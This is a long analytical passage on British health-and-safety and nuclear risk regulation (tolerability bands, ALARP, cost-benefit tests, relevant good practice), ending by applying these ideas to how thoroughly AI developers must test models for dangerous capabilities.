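Regulators sort risks using a framework called tolerability of risk. It grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate, as Fingleton recounts. HSE first published them in 1988. The main text is now HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which extended the framework to all industries in 2001.

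An unacceptable risk is one that society would not normally put up with, whatever the benefits. People will live with a tolerable risk for the sake of what the activity gives them, provided the duty holder has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk is comparable to crossing the road or taking a train. HSE defines the boundaries by a person's annual chance of death, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, repeats its figures:

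| Boundary | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

ONR turns these bands into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Each has a Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. For an individual's risk of dying in a radiation accident, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 1 million. For an accident that kills 100 people or more, the level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million. Other targets limit the radiation dose people receive in normal operation. Two of the Basic Safety Levels for dose, 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public, are also legal limits.

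The regulator uses the bands to decide where to focus, but they do not define the company's duty. ONR accepts that an old plant's risk may be unacceptable even though its operator has done everything reasonably practicable. The operator has then met its duty, but ONR may still shut the plant down. An operator whose plant's risks are broadly acceptable may still be breaking the law, because the duty to make reasonably practicable improvements continues below the Basic Safety Objective, even though ONR does not usually ask for them there.

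Suppose that twenty workers each face a 1 in 2 million chance of death every year, which is well inside the broadly acceptable band. Over 25 years, that amounts to 0.00025 expected deaths, worth £500 if preventing a death is worth £2 million (the figures are invented). A £200 alarm that removed the risk would be worth buying even without a disproportion factor, so the employer must buy it. ONR's policy of not scrutinising risks this small doesn't remove that duty.

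### Listing the options and justifying each refusal

ONR calls the search for precautions "optioneering". A company first establishes what the law requires and which standards apply. It then lists ways to reduce the risk, starting with those that eliminate the hazard, then those that reduce it, then those that control it. If a machine uses flammable hydraulic fluid, the company could switch to a fluid that does not burn, keep less fluid on site, install automatic sprinklers or tell staff to check for leaks. ONR prefers engineered protection such as sprinklers to instructions, which work only if people follow them.

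The list should include partial measures and combinations. A company that cannot reasonably replace the fluid in every machine may still be able to replace it in the hottest ones. The company works down the list and must explain, for each option it rejects, why the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. It should adopt the safest option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. If the work will take two years, ONR expects the company to consider a quicker interim measure. The company should also record what it considered and the reasons for its decision.

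Starting with the safest option, rather than a cheaper one, can change the result. Suppose the fire risk is valued at £100,000 over the machine's life and the disproportion factor is 5 (the figures are invented). The new fluid costs £300,000 and removes the whole risk. Five times £100,000 is £500,000, so the company must switch. But if the company first fits sprinklers, which cost £50,000 and remove 80% of the risk, the remaining risk is valued at £20,000. Five times that is only £100,000, so the cost of the new fluid now looks grossly disproportionate.

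*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors in its Hazardous Installations Directorate (HID), ruled this out. Inspectors were to compare every option with the same starting point, and could not accept a less protective option on the grounds that it was much cheaper. An economist could fairly object that the company then spends an extra £250,000 to remove the last £20,000 of risk, 12.5 times what removing it is worth. The rule makes safety more expensive, but it prevents a company from choosing the starting point that gives the answer it wants.

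The note, which HSE has since withdrawn, also contained a stopping rule. The operator had reduced the risk far enough if neither it nor the inspectors could identify a further precaution that seemed reasonable at first sight. This rule depends heavily on who looks for precautions, so HSE wanted its inspectors to reach a view as a team, and to meet the operator in person whenever an accident could harm many people. A finding that the operator had done enough was provisional, because new technology or knowledge could make another precaution reasonable.

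ONR expects the depth of this work to match the risk. It asks for more rigour when a design is new, the hazard is large or no relevant good practice exists. For routine hazards, a company can usually rely on established precautions instead of analysing every option from scratch.

### The comparison in money

A company can also put figures on both sides. Let *f* be the expected number of accidents a year that a precaution would prevent, *N* the number of people each accident would harm and *T* the number of years. With *C*, *k* and *V* as in the shut-off valve example, except that *V* now covers injuries as well as deaths, the company must take the precaution if

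*C* ≤ *k* × *f* × *N* × *V* × *T*.

If an accident would cause several kinds of harm, the company calculates *N* × *V* for each kind and adds the results.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies this method to a chemical plant that might explode. HSE puts the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant's life at 25 years, so the chance over the plant's life is 1 in 4,000. Each amount in the last column below is the number of people multiplied by the value for each person, divided by 4,000. The money values date from 2003.

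| Harm | People | Value for each person | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely, so spending up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk might be reasonably practicable. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it. The sum is this low because the explosion, which could kill 20 people, is so unlikely that the expected number of deaths over the plant's life is only 0.005.

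The company would have to spend up to £9,283 with a factor of 1, about £18,600 with a factor of 2 and about £27,800 with a factor of 3. A £50,000 precaution that eliminated the risk would be compulsory with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 3. If the precaution only halved the risk, the company could refuse it even with a factor of 10, because the limit would fall to about £46,400.

The estimated frequency of an accident can matter as much as the disproportion factor. HSE warned its major-hazards inspectors that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss would be £92,830, and the company would have to spend up to £928,300 at a disproportion factor of 10. A company that wants to avoid an expensive precaution could therefore gain as much from an estimate of frequency that is ten times too low as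 from cutting the disproportion factor from 10 to 1.

HSE therefore expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the company varies its assumptions to see whether the answer changes. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious value, HSE is not persuaded if the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin. A £200,000 precaution at the chemical plant would cost about 21.5 times its benefit. This exceeds the disproportion factor of 10 by a factor of only about 2.2, so the company would not have a compelling case for refusing the precaution. At £300,000, the ratio would exceed the disproportion factor by a factor of 3.2, and the company's case would be much better.

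The example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to future costs and benefits. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5% a year for costs but an effective rate of 1.5% for safety benefits, because people value safety more as they grow richer. A cost of £1 in 25 years' time counts as about 42p today, and a safety benefit of £1 as about 69p. Discounting the chemical plant's benefits at 1.5% would reduce the total from £9,283 to about £7,700. The 2003 values are also out of date because living standards have risen. In January 2026, the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA, revised its own value for preventing a death (*Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*, 2026).

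### Where the factors come from

John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested the best-known factors at the Sizewell B inquiry. He proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and about 10 for higher risks to the public. HSE describes these figures as rules of thumb.

HSE's note on major hazards gave a disproportion factor of at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Close to the broadly acceptable band, the factor was at least 1 and "possibly at least 2". In between, it was a matter of professional judgement. Fingleton reports a similar range for nuclear plants, from 10 down to 1.

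HSE hesitated between cost-to-benefit ratios of 1 and 2 because, when the estimates are rough, an inspector can't reliably tell a precaution that costs twice its benefit from one that costs the same as its benefit. HSE therefore told inspectors that a company might have to take a precaution at a ratio of 2 even when the risk was already low.

A disproportion factor that rises with the risk counts the size of the risk twice, because a larger risk increases both the benefit of removing it and the factor that multiplies that benefit. The upper risk boundary for a member of the public is a hundred times the lower one. If the factor rises from 1 to 10 between them, the amount a company must be ready to spend to remove the risk rises a thousandfold. This is a policy choice to concentrate spending on the people in most danger. None of these factors came from measuring how much extra protection people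 want, and they have lasted for about forty years mainly because nobody with authority has replaced them.

### What counts as sacrifice

A company can count the profit it loses while fitting a precaution as part of the precaution's cost, but HSE distinguishes lost production from delayed production. If an oil platform stops work for a month, the company can pump the oil later, so it may count the interest it loses by waiting and some extra running costs, but not the full value of the oil. It also may not inflate the cost by pricing a deluxe version of the precaution.

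A company can't count costs to other people when it argues that a precaution is too expensive. If two companies run neighbouring nuclear sites, neither may refuse a precaution because of what the other already spends on the same risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) believes that it cannot lawfully consider national aims such as "keeping the lights on". In its March 2026 response to Fingleton's review, the UK government promised to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth.

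A company's inability to pay is no defence. But if a company faces several risks and lacks the means to tackle them all at once, ONR sometimes lets it count that difficulty as part of the "time" or "trouble" of a precaution. This could justify doing the most urgent work first.

The company must count as benefits all the harms that the precaution would prevent. HSE includes damage to health as well as deaths and injuries, and doubles the value of preventing a death if the cause is cancer. It also accepts savings on evacuation, emergency services and decontamination. A company need not count the damage an accident would do to its reputation or share price, although these losses may persuade its board to take the precaution.

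### Why the calculation is never the whole case

Neither ONR nor HSE accepts a cost-benefit calculation as a complete argument. A company cannot use one to avoid a specific legal duty, or to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. It also cannot reject relevant good practice on cost grounds unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective. In most cases, ONR does not expect a calculation.

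This caution makes sense for rare accidents. No chemical plant has run long enough for anyone to measure an explosion rate of, say, once in 100,000 years, so engineers estimate the rate from a model of how the plant's parts might fail. If they overlook one way for the plant to explode, their estimate leaves out that risk. An engineering argument can overlook it too, but defences such as a strong containment building protect people even when nobody has predicted exactly how an accident will start.

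ONR's position is compatible with Fingleton's call for more cost-benefit analysis. A rough calculation can rule out a precaution that achieves almost nothing, provided the conclusion would hold even if an estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred. The calculation is much less conclusive when the costs and benefits are close, or when the accident frequency is little more than a guess.

### Offshore safety after Piper Alpha

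Britain's offshore safety regime took its present form after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 men. Maintenance workers on the North Sea oil and gas platform had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms then fed the fire.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster and reported in 1990. Until then, offshore law had relied largely on detailed rules, and inspectors checked whether platforms followed them. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. He also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which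 was also responsible for oil production. The government accepted both recommendations, and regulations requiring safety cases followed in 1992.

An offshore operator must write a safety case that identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, assesses the risks and shows how the operator controls them. The regulator must accept the safety case before the platform may operate. In *Edwards*, the National Coal Board should have weighed the risk before the accident, but nobody asked the Board for its reasoning until it was in court. With a safety case, the regulator sees the company's reasoning while there is still time to change the design.

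Similarly, every nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case. In its draft principles, ONR tells operators to identify what they are uncertain about and compensate with cautious assumptions. It also warns that a safety case does not make a plant safe unless people do what the case requires. The government complains that nuclear safety cases have become far too detailed and serve mainly to satisfy regulators.

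Individual risk, the chance that a particular person is killed, does not show whether one accident could kill many people. Suppose each of the 100 workers on a platform has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year (the figures are invented). That risk could come from accidents that kill one worker at a time, or from a single explosion that would kill all 100. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. HSE's major-hazards note therefore told inspectors to consider societal risk, the risk of mass casualties, separately from individual risk. If a precaution was reasonably practicable on either measure, the operator had to take it.

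HSE gave more weight to the consequences when an accident could cause many casualties, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. If there was good reason to think that serious harm might occur, and the science was too uncertain to rule out a precaution on cost, inspectors were to take a precautionary approach, under which a precaution that seemed reasonable at first sight should go ahead. An operator therefore gained little by leaving a serious risk poorly understood.

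### The dispute over 0.02 millisieverts

The most disputed of ONR's targets is the Basic Safety Objective for the public in normal operation, which is 0.02 mSv a year. ONR started from HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, a 1 in 1 million chance of death each year. It converted that risk to a dose using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose of radiation, however small the dose. At the model's rate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert (1,000 mSv), a 1 in 1 million risk corresponds to 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv.

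Fingleton considers this objective far too cautious. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. The government agrees that the objective is "overly conservative" and says this has led regulators to impose upgrades with no health benefit.

The comparison with natural radiation is weaker than it looks, because on the linear model an extra 0.02 mSv adds the same risk whatever someone's natural exposure, and the operator is responsible only for what it adds. Fingleton also points out that operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses of no more than 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year. But those figures are ceilings, and operators are still supposed to reduce doses below them where they reasonably can, whereas the British objective is the level at which the regulator stops asking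 for further reductions.

A better criticism is that the targets have followed the industry's performance. The regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. According to Nuclear Engineering International, ONR itself noted that new estimates of the risk had not prompted the change. If targets follow performance, each improvement becomes the next minimum, whatever it costs and however little it achieves.

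Cutting someone's annual dose from 0.1 mSv to 0.02 mSv removes a risk of 4 in 1 million, according to the linear model. By HSE's own method, which in 2003 valued preventing a death from cancer at about £2.7 million, that is worth roughly £11 a year, or £21 with a disproportion factor of 2. Contrary to the government's suggestion, there is some benefit, but it cannot justify expensive engineering unless a great many people receive the dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose system British law follows, cautions against calculating deaths by adding up very small doses across many people, because the model is so uncertain at that level.

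The government promised an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry and report by June 2026. The government ruled out changing the linear model, the legal dose limits or the tolerability framework. That left the panel little room to raise the objective, which follows arithmetically from the model and the one-in-a-million boundary. To justify a higher figure, the panel would have to explain why "broadly acceptable" should mean something different at a nuclear site.

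ONR (2026) proposed new figures in its July consultation without waiting for the panel. The public figure would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the figure for employees who do not work directly with radiation would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. ONR would also rename the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels", to make clear that they guide inspectors and are not targets for companies. Once a site meets them and its estimate of the risk is credible, inspectors should not seek further improvements.

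ONR based the new public figure on the doses likely around nuclear sites, the accuracy of measurements and the performance of existing and modern plants, rather than deriving it from a level of risk. On the linear model, 0.1 mSv carries an annual risk of 5 in 1 million, but the same draft puts the broadly acceptable boundary at 1 in 1 million. The higher figure may well be sensible, but ONR has not reconciled it with the framework it is supposed to express. According to minutes from the energy department (DESNZ, 2026), campaign groups raised another difficulty at a meeting in May, when they asked what allowance the government makes for women's greater sensitivity to radiation.

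The proposal would not change the legal duty to reduce doses below the new figure where that is reasonably practicable. But the regulator's decision to stop asking whether the operator could do more may be final in practice. A neighbour who develops cancer after decades of very low doses would struggle to prove that the site caused it, so a court is unlikely ever to examine the question.

ONR said it would update its risk framework again after receiving the panel's findings. The consultation closed on 18 September, and the Nuclear Industry Association (2026) expected the final principles in December. Neither the principles nor the findings appeared to be public by early December 2026.

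## When is following established good practice enough?

Most employers never work out a disproportion factor or write a safety case. To keep people away from forklift trucks, a warehouse marks out walkways, puts up barriers and trains its drivers, as other warehouses do. HSE can decide the great majority of cases by checking whether an employer follows existing good practice. It wrote its detailed guidance on evaluating risks for its own inspectors, and *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) says HSE would not expect the average duty holder to look at that guidance.

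Following good practice can be enough because somebody has already weighed the risk against the cost of reducing it. If barriers cost little and prevent many injuries in one warehouse, they will probably do the same in the next, so the second employer need not repeat the analysis. HSE told its major-hazards inspectors that a duty holder need not explicitly consider risk, cost and technical feasibility where good practice fully meets the legal standard. The duty still applies, so an employer that copies a practice unsuited to its premises may be breaking the law.

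### What makes a practice relevant and good

Regulators call these established precautions "relevant good practice", and ONR defines each of the three words. A practice can be a physical measure, such as a guard or backup pump, or an administrative measure, such as a training programme or inspection schedule. It can also be a method of analysing risk. A way of testing an AI model could therefore count as a practice, even though testing doesn't reduce risk by itself.

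"Good" practice means practice good enough to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR distinguishes it from best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires and which its inspectors should not normally consider. For example, if the duty requires a site to have two backup generators and a cautious operator installs four, another operator with the same risks still needs only two.

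A practice is "relevant" only if it fits the circumstances. For example, a handrail that suits an office staircase may not suit a ladder on a ship. ONR expects inspectors to consider where the practice came from, what the law requires in the particular case, and how the site differs from those where the practice developed.

ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Codes of practice that regulators have approved under the 1974 Act or the Energy Act 2013 come first. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, ignoring such a code is not an offence in itself. But if the prosecution proves that a company departed from a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the breach of the law as proved unless satisfied that the company complied in some other way.

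Regulators' published guidance, such as ONR's guides for its inspectors, comes next. It has no such legal effect, but ONR expects a court to find the regulator's view persuasive. Other written sources rank below it, including guidance from government departments, standards bodies, industry associations and professional institutes. Well-established but unwritten industry custom comes last. ONR's inspectors also consider the authority of the relevant standard when deciding what enforcement action to take.

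ONR discourages companies from mixing standards when a single authoritative one covers the whole subject. This is sensible, since a company might otherwise pick the least demanding part of each.

### Where good practice runs out

Relevant good practice is regulatory policy, and no statute mentions it. A company may take a different approach if that reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, although ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice gives. If the company and its regulator disagree, only a court can settle the dispute, and its ruling would in effect define good practice for those circumstances. Following an official code can protect an employer, as it did in *Baker*, but is not guaranteed to.

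Good practice also changes as knowledge and technology improve. ONR expects the operator of an old plant to compare it with modern standards, including those introduced after the plant was built.

Sometimes it is better to wait before designing something in detail. Hitachi-GE, which wanted to build its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in Britain, would not have needed most of its equipment for managing spent fuel until about ten years after the reactor started generating. Sizewell B had only begun using dry casks, which store spent fuel outside a pool, in 2017. ONR's assessment of spent fuel storage for the Hitachi-GE reactor records that good practice might change before the company needed the casks, so it chose not to design that part in detail.

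Good practice is only a starting point for new or very dangerous activities. If the work is too unusual to have an established good practice, or could cause a disaster, HSE expects duty holders to demonstrate explicitly that they have reduced the risk far enough (*Expert guidance on risk management*). Existing guidance may also fail to cover some of the people at risk. HSE warned its major-hazards inspectors that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public.

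A complex plant can be dangerous even if every part follows good practice. A sprinkler and an electrical cabinet might each meet the relevant standard, but a sprinkler installed above the cabinet could short-circuit it. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in Design* therefore requires designers of high-hazard facilities to consider the risks of the whole facility as well as those of its components.

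### The charge that standards only go up

Fingleton accepts that good practice is useful but argues that the nuclear industry misuses it. Companies treat ONR's guidance as a list of requirements because they think following it is the easiest way to get approval. Some even call it "regulatory good practice". Companies that lack the expertise to defend a different approach rely on the guidance most.

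According to Fingleton, this makes standards rise over time. The latest plant and its safety case influence what people regard as good practice, and both companies and inspectors then treat that as compulsory for the next plant. Demands grow "with no clear link to an increase in risk", which raises costs and discourages new technology.

But standards can properly rise even when the risk stays the same. Suppose a sensor would prevent £50,000 worth of harm and the disproportion factor is 2, so a company must pay up to £100,000 for it (the figures are invented). If the sensor's price falls from £300,000 to £30,000, the law begins to require it, even though the plant is no more dangerous. Fingleton's objection is sound when the price is still £300,000 and an inspector demands the sensor merely because another company chose to buy one.

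His main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the design for which some inspectors proposed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR examined it under Generic Design Assessment, the process for reviewing reactor designs before they are built in Britain. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is normal for boiling water reactors, and Hitachi-GE cited international experience to show that this was safe enough. Some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a fundamentally different reactor, had a lift limit of 30 centimetres. Besides the ramp, they proposed a second lifting system or a major redesign of the building. Fingleton says that some of these changes would have increased the risk, and that ONR accepted the original design only after a long and expensive dispute.

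ONR's assessment of the reactor's mechanical engineering says that assessors looked more closely wherever the design appeared not to meet British good practice, such as in the system for moving and lowering spent fuel. The closer scrutiny was reasonable, but if Fingleton's account is right, the inspectors mistakenly applied an existing limit from one kind of reactor to another. The case is therefore weak evidence that standards keep rising.

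Companies can resist such demands. Fingleton reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months. But he found that some companies new to Britain feared that arguing would damage their reputation with regulators.

### What the government and ONR have done about it

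In Recommendation 7, Fingleton asked regulators to make clear by June 2026 that their guidance is not a set of rules, and to leave companies to identify the good practice that applies to them, including practice from other high-hazard industries. Fingleton thinks the nuclear industry could learn from aviation, oil and gas, and pharmaceuticals, which manage serious hazards and still bring new products to market quickly.

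The energy department had already been working on the problem with regulators and companies, and it published the resulting principles in November 2025, the same month as Fingleton's review. DESNZ's *Ways of Working* (2025) asks both sides to agree early in a project which good practice is likely to apply, and to be able to explain why it is relevant. Where a definitive practice exists, they should consider accepting it without a new study from first principles. They should also keep to earlier decisions unless circumstances have changed, and guard against "ratcheting up" of requirements.

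These principles would have helped in the boiling water reactor case, because the inspectors would have had to explain at the start why a limit from Sizewell B was relevant. But the principles impose no new obligations, and they include no way to distinguish unjustified ratcheting from a proper response to better or cheaper technology. A company that thinks an inspector has gone too far can seek a second opinion or appeal to someone more senior, but it must still challenge its regulator to do so.

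ONR also set up a policy team to run workshops on good practice for inspectors and companies, as it announced in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). By including its own inspectors, ONR tacitly accepted that they had misunderstood the concept too.

On 30 September 2026, ONR published a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. Its summary emphasises that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice, and lists the sources inspectors may consider, including approved codes, international practice and practice in other industries. ONR says the policy supports efficient regulation without lowering standards. Much of this repeats ONR's October 2025 guide, so the policy will make a difference only if inspectors change how they work.

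Fingleton wants companies to identify what counts as good practice, while ONR's 2025 guide gives regulators that role in specific situations. Companies know their plants better than regulators do, but they save money if the standard is low. Inspectors do not pay for the precautions they ask for, and may face blame if they ask for too few. It is probably best for the company to propose and justify a practice, and for the regulator to be free to reject it.

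### What could count as good practice for elicitation?

No British regulator appears to have issued a code or guidance on how hard an AI developer must try to draw out a model's capabilities, so the available material would fall in the lower half of ONR's ranking.

| Source, from most to least weight | Nearest equivalent for elicitation |
|---|---|
| Approved code of practice | None apparent in Britain |
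| Published regulatory guidance | None apparent in Britain |
| Other written sources | Guidance from evaluators, government institutes, industry bodies and standards bodies |
| Unwritten custom | What developers actually do, as their system cards describe it |

METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation are among the most specific. METR asks testers to work out why each of a model's failed attempts went wrong, which gives them a practical way to check whether their own methods are holding the model back. If the model refused the task or misused a tool, a little more work might fix the problem, so the failure is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

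In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a protocol for elicitation experiments. The institute does not regulate developers, so its protocol would rank with guidance from other government departments, below guidance from a regulator. The institute is more credible than a developer on how much testing is enough because it has no product to sell.

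The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded, published a report on capability assessments in 2025. Such a report can show what competitors agree on, but companies with different methods and budgets find it easier to agree on general principles than on amounts of work. Formal standards are more general still. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation should manage AI but does not specify how thoroughly to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities.

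System cards, the reports developers publish about new models, describe tests they have run. They can be very detailed, but each describes one company's choices, and the company decides what to include. A technique becomes custom only when many developers use it routinely.

These sources agree most on which techniques to use: testing a model that rarely refuses, giving it tools and a scaffold, allowing repeated attempts and plenty of computation, and studying the failures. Anthropic already regarded some of these as basic in 2024, so a developer that omitted them now would need a good explanation. Fine-tuning belongs on the list mainly where an attacker could also fine-tune the model.

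There is no comparable agreement on how much of each technique is enough. An inspector can measure a guard rail and compare its height with a standard. The inspector could also check that an AI developer had used a scaffold when testing a model, but would have no standard for how good the scaffold should have been or whether the developer should have made ten attempts or a thousand. An inspector could therefore use existing practice to identify a developer that had done obviously too little, but a careful developer could not use it to decide when to stop testing.

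The most advanced models also meet both of HSE's conditions for an explicit demonstration, since the work is new and developers say it could lead to catastrophe. For these models, even a complete list of techniques would be only a starting point. Following the list might be enough for a small model that is clearly weaker than models people have already tested thoroughly.

Earlier tests could help a developer decide where to start testing a new model, but they could not replace new tests, even if the model seemed very similar to its predecessor. ONR allows a reactor operator to use an existing plant as a template for the next one without reopening every decision, if the overall risk is low and not too much time has passed. But two reactors built from the same drawings should behave in much the same way, whereas further training can give a model abilities that its predecessor lacked.

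HSE's warning about complex plants also applies to capability testing. A developer might test separately whether a model can find software flaws and whether it can write convincing emails, and conclude from each result that the risk is low. But an attacker could use a convincing email to trick an employee into revealing a password, then use software flaws to move through the company's network. Good practice would have to include tests of such combinations.

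### Could developers agree to do too little?

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so their habits could easily become the industry's custom. Suppose again that a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, and that every developer tests it with ten attempts. Each developer then has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has an 87% chance. Each developer would probably miss the danger but could still say that it had tested as thoroughly as its competitors.

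This defence fails under ONR's definition, because a practice is good only if it reduces the risk far enough, however many companies follow it. Courts elsewhere have taken a similar view of custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

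A regulator must be independent enough to tell an industry that its usual practice is inadequate. ONR's independence is in dispute. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in 2026 ONR created a forum where industry chief executives meet regulators and government, partly to deal with behaviour that causes unnecessary delay. In November, ONR's chief executive signed a letter to the Chancellor on the forum's behalf. A former chief nuclear inspector said that a regulator cannot "have a shared purpose with the industry that it is regulating" (Pashby, *Former nuclear chief inspector 'uncomfortable' with letter sent to chancellor*, 2026). The joint letter does not show that ONR has lowered any standard, but it could make people less willing to believe ONR when it says that a common practice is good enough.

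The danger is greater for AI. A nuclear company that is unsure what its inspector wants tends to do more, because it needs approval, whereas an AI developer without such an inspector saves time and money by doing less. Competition helps a little, since a developer that publishes more thorough tests makes its rivals look careless. Outside testers can also reveal what a developer missed. Even so, common practice among developers should carry little weight until someone independent has checked that it works. Guidance from evaluators and government institutes is a better starting point.

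### Could a checklist go out of date?

An official checklist would give developers more certainty, but whoever issued it would have to keep revising it. Britain has not always kept its approved codes up to date. Ragnar Löfstedt's 2011 review for the government, *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, found that some codes were out of date and others were too long, technical and complex. It recommended that HSE review all of them. The noise code in *Baker* was about 17 years old when stricter regulations took effect.

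An AI checklist would go out of date much faster. If one had set Anthropic's 1% figure as a standard, developers could have kept using that figure long after they knew it was a poor guide. Anthropic dropped it after about a year.

Section 17 of the 1974 Act solves part of this problem by letting a company depart from an approved code if it can show that it complied with the law in another way. A company can therefore use a better method, but it has little incentive to look for one, since following the old method is cheaper and easier to defend.

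A code for elicitation could separate the aim from the methods. The code itself could require a developer to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker. A separate list could describe the techniques currently needed to do that, and expire after, say, six months unless it was renewed. The list would be expensive to maintain, and developers could not be sure a year ahead which tests they would have to run. Whoever maintained it would also have to justify each new technique by what it finds and what it costs, or the list would grow in the way Fingleton describes.

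ONR's approach to old plants suggests that when the list changed, a developer would also have to consider whether to test its released models again with the new techniques. Even then, the list would cover only the dangerous capabilities its writers had thought of, so a developer could complete every test on it without looking for others.

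## How hard must a duty holder look for a risk it does not know about?

British law has separate, differently worded duties to control a risk and to find out whether there is one. In a mine, for example, deciding whether to prop a loose wall falls under the first duty, and checking whether the wall is loose falls under the second. The gross disproportion test applies to the duty to control risks, but it is much less clear that it applies to the search for them.

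### The duty to assess

The duty to look rests largely on regulation 3 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*. Every employer must make a "suitable and sufficient assessment" of the risks its work creates for its employees and other people, to identify the measures it needs to take to comply with safety law. The employer must review the assessment if it has reason to suspect that the assessment is no longer valid, or if circumstances have changed significantly. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) still described the basic duty in these terms in August 2025.

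Unlike the general duties in the 1974 Act, regulation 3 does not contain the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". The omission looks deliberate, because the Manual Handling Operations Regulations 1992, quoted in a judgment published by The National Archives, apply those words to one duty but not to another in the same regulation. An employer must avoid risky lifting "so far as is reasonably practicable", and must make a "suitable and sufficient assessment" of any that it cannot avoid, with no such limit on the assessment.

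An employer therefore cannot defend a poor assessment simply by showing that the cost of a better one would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer also does not bear the burden of proof, because section 40 shifts it to the defendant only for duties with a "practicable" limit. ONR states that its ALARP guide does not apply to duties without the words "so far as is reasonably practicable".

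But "sufficient" must have some limit. Brightmine's *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1992*, a guide to the previous version of the regulations, says an assessment must identify the significant risks arising from the work. ONR expects the effort put into an assessment to match the risk, as it does when a company compares precautions. This is slightly circular, because the employer does not know the size of the risk until it has looked. In practice, the employer has to start with a rough idea of the worst that could happen, and look harder if that is very bad.

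The purpose of the assessment is to decide what precautions are needed, which suggests another limit on how hard a duty holder must look. A workshop that already keeps all its solvents in sealed, ventilated cabinets need not commission a study of exactly how toxic each one is if no possible result would call for a further precaution.

Gross disproportion could still be relevant, because an inspection or a test may itself be one of the reasonably practicable steps that sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act require. An employer prosecuted for leaving out a test could reply that its cost would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. That argument is plausible, but no court appears to have ruled on it. The better view is that "suitable and sufficient" sets the main standard for the search, and gross disproportion affects it only indirectly.

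### Which risks must an employer think about?

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in a museum's cooling towers. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because "risk" in section 3 includes the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to prove that the bacteria had reached anybody.

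The risk must be real. A headmaster was prosecuted after a pupil died from jumping off some steps at school, and the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal. The prosecution had to prove a real risk "as opposed to a fanciful or hypothetical risk", as Estates Gazette reports. After two workers died when their equipment touched an overhead electricity cable, HSE argued that employers should take reasonable steps even against unforeseeable risks. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, as *HSE loses appeal in unforseeable risks case* (Thomas, 2006) reports.

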